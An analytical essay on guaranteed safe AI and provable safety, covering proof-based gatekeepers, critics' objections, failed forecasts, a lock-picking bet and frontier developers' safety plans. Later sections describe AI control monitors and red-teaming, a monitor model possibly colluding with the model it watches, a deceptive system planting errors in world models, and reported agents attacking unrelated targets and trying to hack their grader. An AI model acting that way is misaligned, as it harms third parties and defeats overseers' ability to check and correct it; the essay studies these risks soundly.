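Ammann also argues that proofs can help parties who do not trust each other. If two governments agreed to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, they might have to share commercial and military secrets to show each other, with ordinary tests and records, that they were complying. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A data centre could use one to prove that the operations in its chips' usage records add up to less than the limit, without disclosing what it trained or how.

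The proof would cover only the records, so it would not expose an undeclared data centre or a meter that undercounts. The governments would still need inspectors, who would have much less to check. In May 2026 Ammann listed matching a proof to the right system among ARIA's open challenges. Shared proof is also useful only to parties who want an agreement, and by then ARIA had decided that an early agreement was less likely.

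### Competing with unverified AI

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds predicted that explicit software would not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He said people should use verified software where it performs better, but would still have to deal with the risks everywhere else. Another critic thought that demanding a proof for every potentially dangerous application would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification. Omohundro replied that an AI which cannot supply a proof "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting".

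The critic and Omohundro could both be right, since the critic was predicting what would sell and Omohundro was saying what people should allow. Dalrymple never expected verified AI to match unrestricted AI across the whole economy, so his founding thesis depended on an agreement between rivals. Without one, a company that accepted only verified actions could lose most of its business to competitors that did not.

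Verified AI has better prospects in industries that already require assurance. On a power grid, for example, a verified controller would compete with existing methods rather than with general agents. Soteria made agents more useful on airline and retail tasks. But across 38 studies, Dantas found that monitoring an agent while it works was the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and it gives guarantees only for the next step or a short period. No approach was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to what people meant and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

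New laws could change the terms of competition. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (summer 2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro expected governments to act only after AI had caused serious harm, for example by bringing down a power grid. They wanted detailed plans and small working demonstrations ready by then, and cited a prediction market that gave a 29 per cent chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026. The strategy is sensible, but the demonstrations have to exist before the disaster. Verified software could now supply some of them, but ARIA's application teams have yet to publish a verified controller.

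### When someone puts a tool in a loop

Some advocates hoped to avoid the risks of agents by building only tools, meaning AI systems that solve the problems people give them and take no actions of their own. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because, as soon as somebody releases such a tool, a user can turn it into an agent with a few lines of code. The code asks the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, then sends the commands to the robot, reports the result to the tool and asks again.

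Omohundro does not deny that this is easy. He prefers AI that accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs. He would also protect infrastructure against people who build agents anyway. He noted that governments could control powerful AI more easily if it required trillion-dollar data centres. But small models were already doing well at mathematics in early 2025, and he feared that even AI running on a phone might be able to cause harm.

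A proof about each answer does not make the loop safe. Suppose a tool proves that its pump command raises the level of a tank by exactly 1, and the level must not exceed 10. If the level starts at 5 and the loop sends the command six times, the level reaches 11 and the tank overflows, even though all six proofs are valid. A gatekeeper built into the pump would check the level before each command and block the sixth.

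A user can leave out a gatekeeper that is part of the AI software, but would find it much harder to remove one from a pump that somebody else owns. That difference supports Omohundro's emphasis on infrastructure, though his approach also means protecting every dangerous machine separately. ARIA's current plans do not depend on AI remaining a tool, since Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of ARIA's software.

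### Whether safety requires a proof

Omohundro also argues that formal methods are "not optional". He says Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a formal proof exists for any safety property a system has. He adds that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident, so people will have to design them with explicit formal models.

The theorem applies to first-order logic, the usual language for stating mathematical axioms, and guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. A statement can fail this condition even if it is true in the structure people have in mind, because the same axioms can also describe other structures in which it is false.

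Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and opens a chemical valve if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens and the program is safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the program is safe. The completeness theorem then implies that some structure satisfies the axioms and contains a step at which the search succeeds. That step's number is larger than every ordinary number, so no real computer ever reaches it and no attacker can exploit it. Stronger axioms could prove the program safe, but people would then have to trust those axioms.

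Engineers rarely face such cases. Dougherty points out that a program that crashes only if a famous conjecture in number theory is false is bad code. A real computer also has a finite number of states, so given a full description of the computer, a proof of any safety property it has can in principle check every state. But that proof may be far too long to carry out, and the theorem does not guarantee a shorter one, though one may exist. A device with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

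Much real security relies on attacks being impractical rather than impossible. Nobody can prove that ordinary encryption is impossible to break, because anyone can break it by guessing the key. People rely on it because trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends mainly on his claim that complex systems are rarely safe by accident. This is well supported for software under attack, because AI keeps finding serious flaws in programs that experts have tested for years. But designers have remedies besides proof, such as simplifying a system, disconnecting it from the internet or limiting the damage it can do. Dalrymple and colleagues make a weaker claim. They accept that their framework may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees, and suggest that researchers might instead extract readable decision rules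 from a neural network.

### Forecasts compared with events

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that provable safety would "soon be technically feasible" with the help of advanced AI. A year later, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to reach PhD-level theorem proving in about two years. They thought AI might then need only an afternoon to write a verified program for controlling an industrial process, which could take a software team a year. Dickson expected AI to make a decisive difference only once it was superintelligent, if at all. One reader of the 2024 document thought the whole plan would take at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project".

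The advocates were right about theorem proving. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. General-purpose models have since produced proofs for software in everyday use, and this did not require superintelligence. If Dickson's forecast covered finding proofs, it was too pessimistic, but most of Dickson's objections were about modelling the world.

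Society has changed much less than the advocates hoped. Goldhaber and Omohundro described one scenario in which groups would adapt Meta's Llama 4 in 2025 to write verified software and hardware, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear". Instead, AI has so far made vulnerabilities easier to find. A reader had warned in 2024 that changing programmers' habits and replacing physical infrastructure would be the slow part.

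Tegmark and Omohundro had also counted on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their answers. In 2024, Gross and colleagues tried to use it to produce compact proofs about networks, an attempt Dougherty regards as close to a negative result. Even for toy models, the computation a proof required grew almost with the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width required nearly eight times as much computation.

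Modelling and specification have advanced more slowly than proofs. In early 2025 Ammann expected AI assistants for mathematical modelling to arrive soon, much as coding assistants had. She pointed to WorldCoder, a system that writes its model of an environment as a program. Language models can now draft rules for people to correct, but Dantas still calls the specification bottleneck "real and underaddressed". ARIA's modelling language was unfinished in September 2026.

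Feedback partly explains this difference. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks ways of checking an AI's research in eight tiers, from a sound proof checker at the top to the AI's own judgement at the bottom, and finds that most research by AI agents relies on the lower tiers. A proof checker gives a reliable verdict on every attempt, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. But somebody has to write the formal statement first, and no checker can confirm that a world model leaves nothing out.

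Suppose a team claims that events missing from its model of a chemical plant occur less than once in a million hours. To support this with 95 per cent confidence from observation alone, the team would need about 3 million hours without such an event, or about 340 years at one plant. Data from many similar plants would shorten the wait, and established physics can replace some of the observation, but faster AI would not speed up the plant's operation.

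People are also a bottleneck, partly by design. Ammann does not want AI to take over world modelling completely, because a deceptive system could plant errors that the proofs would rely on. *Asking the Right Question* is optimistic about having people check a short, readable statement while a machine checks the long proof. This suits a theorem or a compression library, but a world model of a power grid is unlikely to be short.

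Good definitions can take a long time to develop. One reader who had worked in cryptography said that researchers there needed decades to define security properly, and that proofs based on wrong definitions were still appearing. Dougherty is optimistic about specifying programs that only compute an answer from their inputs, but calls specifications for programs with wider effects "far future space age scifi tech".

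### The "vaporware" charge and the lock bet

Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a term for products that are announced but never delivered. He said more papers would not persuade him, but he would love to see a demonstration project. Goldhaber thought it was unfair to say this less than a year after the position paper, and rejected a comparison with *Duke Nukem Forever*, a video game that took 14 years to come out. He knew of nobody who had promised major projects in 2024, and some researchers had deliberately started with conceptual work while they waited for AI to get better at proofs and programming. He agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

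His answer was reasonable in early 2025, but he had said the ARIA-funded projects should serve as tests, and ARIA has since cancelled its central demonstration. The charge is therefore harder to answer for the full design applied to physical systems, but it no longer applies to verified software, which people can download and check.

The two men also have a bet on one physical demonstration. Among the 14 projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggested in 2024 was a mechanical lock that nobody could pick, with a proof to that effect. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to 10 to 1, that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, explaining that he was saying such projects should happen, not that they would. Goldhaber accepted, on these terms:

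- Hatfield-Dodds stakes $10,000 and Goldhaber $1,000.
- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, the verification covers mechanical picking, and somebody has made at least three consistent copies.
- If all of that exists, Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock by the end of 2027 and failed. Hatfield-Dodds wins if an attempt succeeds.
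- If it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, or nobody makes a credible attempt to pick one, each man gives half his stake to a charity they agree on.
- The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys that are secure against picking, and the lockpickers must be able to study it in advance.
- A member of the team that runs LessWrong acts as arbiter and can defer to a majority of the team.

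A lock is a good test because it is small and its world model doesn't have to include human psychology. In an ordinary lock, the part that senses the key also checks it, so a picker can feel when each pin is in the right position. Five pins with ten possible heights each give 100,000 combinations, but a picker who can feel the pins one at a time needs at most 50 trials. Omohundro proposes separating sensing from checking, so that the part an attacker can reach contains no information about the correct key.

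Specifying what counts as "picking" a lock is harder. Readers asked whether it would include using a custom-built device, such as an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro answered that any security claim is relative to a stated class of attackers. A lock proven secure against the listed tools could therefore still be opened with a new one.

At these odds, Goldhaber needs a 1 in 11 chance of winning, about 9 per cent, to break even. In a later, undated comment he put his chance below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical equipment to start within six months and had seen none. He did not concede, since he was still unsure how much AI alone might speed up the work.

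In July 2026 the discussion thread still showed no settlement and no verified lock. In early December the first deadline is less than four weeks away, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win unless somebody already has a verified design and can quickly make three copies. He had offered to make bets conditional on a registered attempt, but the agreed terms contain no such condition. If he wins because nobody tried, that will be evidence of how little effort went into physical demonstrations, but it won't show whether a provably unpickable lock is possible.

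## What frontier developers said and did

Only the company that runs a general-purpose model can route every output through a gatekeeper, so the ultimate aim of guaranteed safe AI depends on a few developers. Some of their employees argued for or against the idea, but an employee's opinion does not commit the company. A company may also use formal proofs to find bugs or train models without accepting the framework. The most direct evidence of a company's position is in its safety plans and the laws it asks for.

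### Employees on both sides

Christian Szegedy was the only one of the 2024 position paper's seventeen authors who listed a frontier developer as an employer. Dalrymple and colleagues give his affiliation on the first page as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He was one of xAI's 12 founding members, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026).

Szegedy was working on automated reasoning before xAI existed. *Christian Szegedy*, a profile from the machine-learning podcast TWIML, traces this work to 2016, when he co-wrote DeepMath, the first demonstration that large neural networks could help prove theorems at scale. He is also known for discovering adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Dalrymple and colleagues count a 2020 paper of his among the central examples of the guaranteed safe approach. His signature is therefore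 good evidence that a leading researcher at a frontier developer believed in the idea, but weak evidence that xAI supported it.

Szegedy's signature is not evidence of what xAI does now. He left the company in February 2025, nine months after the paper appeared, and later became chief scientist at Morph Labs, a smaller company. The Next Web (2026) reported that by late March 2026 all of Musk's co-founders had left and SpaceX had bought xAI, which Musk said he was rebuilding "from the foundations up".

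In spring 2024, Hatfield-Dodds described himself on his forum profile as a member of Anthropic's technical staff who was working on a PhD on learning, testing and verification. He had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted, so he knew the plan well when he turned down an offer to be a co-author. He disputes the paper's core claims, above all the claim that anyone can write world models that are both sound and useful.

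Hatfield-Dodds also had long experience with testing, an alternative to proof. He said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about a million developers use his testing library, Hypothesis. A programmer states a property, such as that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and the library generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. This search can miss a rare failure that a proof would rule out, but it does not require a full specification first. He therefore knows from practice how much a specification can differ from the code and how much the code can differ from the real world.

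He was speaking only for himself, though readers could easily have taken his criticism for Anthropic's position because several of his forum posts were about the company's policies.

As a grant-maker in 2024, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was pessimistic about the approach. The following year he became a core contributor to the company's safety plan. One supporter and two sceptics are too few to show what researchers at these companies generally think.

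### Google DeepMind's safety plan

The clearest engagement with the 2024 position paper by a company is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. The plan covers systems that match the top 1 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It cites the position paper in a discussion of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

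They consider two kinds of safety case practical so far. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause severe harm, or that safeguards would prevent that harm even if the model tried to cause it. Both arguments will probably become insufficient as models improve, so they also list more speculative ones that need substantial research. These would rely on tests of how the model behaves in realistic traps, on what training rewards, on an understanding of the model's internal processes, or on proof.

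They cite Dalrymple and his co-authors when discussing proof. A developer might prove that "the AI system will not do X" for every possible input. They say this is currently feasible only for small neural networks, though developers might manage it for parts of larger systems.

This repeats the objection about the size of neural networks, which is a good reason not to verify a whole language model. But it overlooks the gatekeeper and gives no reason to reject one, since a gatekeeper checks outputs rather than weights.

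Shah and colleagues have another doubt that does apply to gatekeepers. They would ideally like theoretical guarantees, but they find it unclear whether a mathematical theory of open-ended deployment is possible. Ammann reached much the same conclusion about chatbots. Google DeepMind is mainly concerned with general-purpose models, so it has little use for a method that supporters recommend for narrower systems.

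Because Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, they also want safety measures that they can add quickly to existing ways of training and running models. Methods with stronger guarantees might not be ready in time. They do recommend investing in formal methods and in theoretical work on agents and deep learning, though this research may take longer to produce results. They are less hopeful about reverse-engineering a network from its weights, which they call extremely ambitious and unlikely to scale. Gross and colleagues took this approach in their attempt at compact proofs.

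The developers' confidence in testing depends on the assumption that AI capabilities will rise gradually as they add computing power and research effort. Each new model would then be only somewhat more capable than one that people have already studied, and developers could find the flaws in a safety method before a much stronger model exploits them. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proof because they expected people to face a machine that could get past any test, but if progress is gradual enough, developers may never have to face such a machine unprepared.

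Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. Suppose each tenfold increase in research effort produces one manageable step in capability, and people need six months to study each step. People can keep up if the steps come a year apart, but if AI takes over the research and the steps come every month, five more models will arrive before anyone finishes studying the first. Shah and colleagues expect that AI may have to do more of the safety research in that case.

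### Checking outputs without proofs

Two measures in Google DeepMind's plan resemble a gatekeeper. One is a shield, like those that Alshiekh and colleagues built in 2017. The idea did not come from the position paper, since Shah and colleagues cite a 2018 account of an AI system for cooling data centres that used a shield, among other precautions, to keep conditions within safe limits.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" recommends using shields, which check that an AI system's actions are safe, to guard against mistakes. A mistake here is harm that the system causes without knowing it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A shield would help only if its model of the grid included that information.

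Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave mistakes out of their main plan because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from them unlikely. A power grid was the obvious candidate for ARIA's original demonstration, but by their reasoning a verified grid controller would have addressed one of the less urgent dangers.

To guard against an AI system that knowingly causes harm, they propose treating the model like an employee who may be working against the company. In this approach, called AI control, the developer limits what the model can reach and monitors everything it produces. A monitor that uses little compute checks every output and passes suspicious ones to a more capable monitor that uses more. Like a gatekeeper, the monitor stands between the model and the world, but it estimates whether an output is harmful and does not need a proof.

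An imperfect monitor can still be useful if people act on what it finds. Suppose it catches 99 per cent of harmful actions, independently each time, and the model attempts 100 of them. If nobody intervenes, the probability that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer shuts the model down the first time the monitor catches it, a harmful action can get through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a probability of 1 per cent. If a catastrophe takes three harmful actions in a row, the probability of catastrophe falls to 0.01³, or one in a million.

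These figures are reliable only if each attempt has an independent chance of getting past the monitor. A model that finds a kind of action the monitor cannot detect will get through every time. To look for such gaps, developers have a red team stand in for the untrusted model and try to get harmful outputs past the monitor. Shah and colleagues accept that these tests are better at finding weaknesses than at establishing guarantees.

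The monitor may also be an AI model that colludes with the one it watches, so they suggest using weaker models that people have more reason to trust. A small proof checker avoids this problem because it has no goals and anyone can inspect it. However, a monitor can assess medical advice or an email, for which nobody can write a specification. That is a large practical advantage for a company that sells a general-purpose assistant.

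### Anthropic's risk levels and Amodei's proposals

The position paper borrowed Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which classify AI systems by how dangerous they could be. In 2024, many language models appeared to be at ASL-2, which means they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities that were not yet of much practical use to an attacker. A system reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows a low level of autonomy. Dalrymple and colleagues expected that, from ASL-3 onwards, developers would need guarantees based on a world model.

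The borrowing is evidence that Anthropic influenced the paper, not the reverse, but it also provides a way to check the paper's forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents in September 2026. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Such agents clearly have at least a low level of autonomy, so AI has reached the stage at which the paper forecast that testing would no longer be enough.

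Anthropic's published methods still rely heavily on testing. Its *Voluntary Commitments* lists regular evaluations, red-teaming and threat modelling, in which staff and outside experts work out how someone might cause a catastrophe. Hatfield-Dodds had recommended threat modelling as a better use of time than building a world model.

Amodei responded to the incident by calling for slower progress. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

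He turned these ideas into an outline for legislation two months later. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, dates the essay to 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
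- control over the pace of frontier AI as a whole

None of the five requires proof. Verification is important in Amodei's plan, but it means checking whether a company keeps its promises. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who attends meetings and reads internal records could discover that a company had skipped a safety test. A verifier in the position paper's sense would instead establish what an AI system can do to the world, which even an honest company may not know.

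Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but that the right choices can make them very small. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI also accept some risk, but they want a numerical limit on it and a mathematical argument that the system stays below that limit. A legal duty to assess risks would not by itself require either, because companies could meet it with the tests they already run.

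Amodei's plan has more in common with the political half of Dalrymple's founding thesis. Amodei and Dalrymple both want rival developers and governments to hold back together, and both expect this to be hard to verify. By May 2026, ARIA had largely given up hope of an early agreement. Four months later, the head of a frontier developer was publicly asking for restraint because of a dangerous incident and faster progress, not because anyone had built a working gatekeeper.

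Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used them to study current models and improve their training. In Dalrymple's model, the safer path would still take 13 years after a successful programme. Rivals are more likely to accept Amodei's shorter delay. His version would also let them release general-purpose models without a gatekeeper once the evaluators are satisfied.

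Amodei describes a way for a safety method to spread without a treaty, which he calls a "race to the top". When one company adopts a good practice, researchers choose to work there because of it, and competitors copy the practice to attract them. He tells new recruits to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. A gatekeeper could spread this way if a leading developer adopted one first and recruits cared about it. But researchers also want to work on the most capable models, and a company that accepted only verified outputs would have a much less versatile product.

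His proposals are not yet law. Stanton reports that US AI legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have called for a bill. The White House may resist it.

### Proofs for other purposes

Developers have been much quicker to adopt proof for mathematics and software. This work includes some of the framework's components. Its guarantees can be strong, but most of them don't cover the behaviour of a general-purpose model.

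| Work | World model | Specification | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaProof | None needed | The statement of a theorem | The theorem follows from the axioms |
| Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries | Limited to how the software runs | Security properties of the code | The code has those properties, if the description of how it runs is right |
| Google's proofs about Signal | Limited to the software and its cryptography | Properties of the messaging protocol | The protocol has those properties under the stated assumptions |
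| Google's policy monitor for AI agents | Error rates of the tools that label data, measured by testing | A written policy | An upper bound on the probability that an action breaks the policy |

AlphaProof needs the least from a world model because a theorem is not about the physical world. The Lean checker is an excellent verifier, but it would also accept a proof of a theorem that was useful to a criminal. The software proofs protect people who use the libraries or send messages, but they do not restrict what Claude or Gemini may do when somebody asks for help with an attack.

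The policy monitor is closest to the original design because it sits between an agent and its tools. It is also the only example in the table that directly limits a language-model agent.

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and ARIA all want to use AI to strengthen society's defences, a goal that has become more important since 2024. Shah and colleagues want AI to help patch vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure quickly. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people have built carelessly or used maliciously. ARIA's revised programme has the same purpose but relies on proofs, because Ammann doubts that defenders can install patches fast enough. A developer could therefore support ARIA's current work without being interested in gatekeepers.

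Amazon gave money to Atlas Computing, but none of it went directly to Atlas's project on guaranteed safe AI. Atlas also helps to formalise Amazon code whose specification is ordinary arithmetic, so a proof would guarantee only that the code's answers are correct.

### What ARIA hoped the companies would do

ARIA's plans always depended on frontier developers, but the role it wanted them to play changed. In its 2025 call for a machine-learning organisation, ARIA described frontier AI as one of the ingredients of the gatekeeper, to be combined with human expertise. Developers could fill this role by selling access to their models, without being involved in the project. The team behind Soteria, the system that verifies agents' plans, used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in this way.

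After cancelling that organisation, Dalrymple hoped frontier companies would take a more active part. He told ARIA in November 2025 that they were eager for new, difficult tasks to train their models on. These could include verifying a firewall or a cryptographic protocol, and ARIA would supply the tools and examples for free. He called this a "win-win" because models that had practised with ARIA's tools would later make them more useful to everyone else.

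Developers have a reason to train models with proof checkers, which are harder to cheat than a set of tests, but they do not need ARIA's tools for this. Lean, Dafny and Verus already have working checkers and thousands of exercises, while the language at the centre of ARIA's toolkit was still unfinished in September 2026. No company appears to have reported training a model on ARIA's tools. The tools would be more useful to developers if they could check claims about physical systems with unknown probabilities, which existing exercises rarely cover. That would also give developers a commercial reason to make their AI systems better at writing world models, where progress has been slowest.

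### How far each company went

No frontier developer is known to have required a proof of safety before releasing a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind's safety plan cites the position paper and considers what such proofs might contribute, which counts as discussing the framework, the first degree of uptake. The policy monitor by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind is more technically advanced and has something like all three of the framework's components, but it is not known to derive from the framework.

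The record shows that an Anthropic employee, Hatfield-Dodds, discussed guaranteed safe AI in a personal capacity. Anthropic's software proofs would count as the third degree, building one component, if the company had done them for guaranteed safe AI, but there is no sign that it did. An xAI co-founder went further by signing the paper, but he also acted as an individual. Amazon's gift to Atlas Computing falls just short of the second degree, which requires funding the framework itself.

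Of the frontier developers, OpenAI and Meta show the least evidence of taking up guaranteed safe AI. None of the position paper's seventeen authors listed either company as an affiliation, neither company had a named speaker at the 2025 San Francisco summit, and neither is among Atlas Computing's named donors. None of this is evidence of any degree of uptake, but it doesn't rule out the first degree, because a company could show interest in other places.
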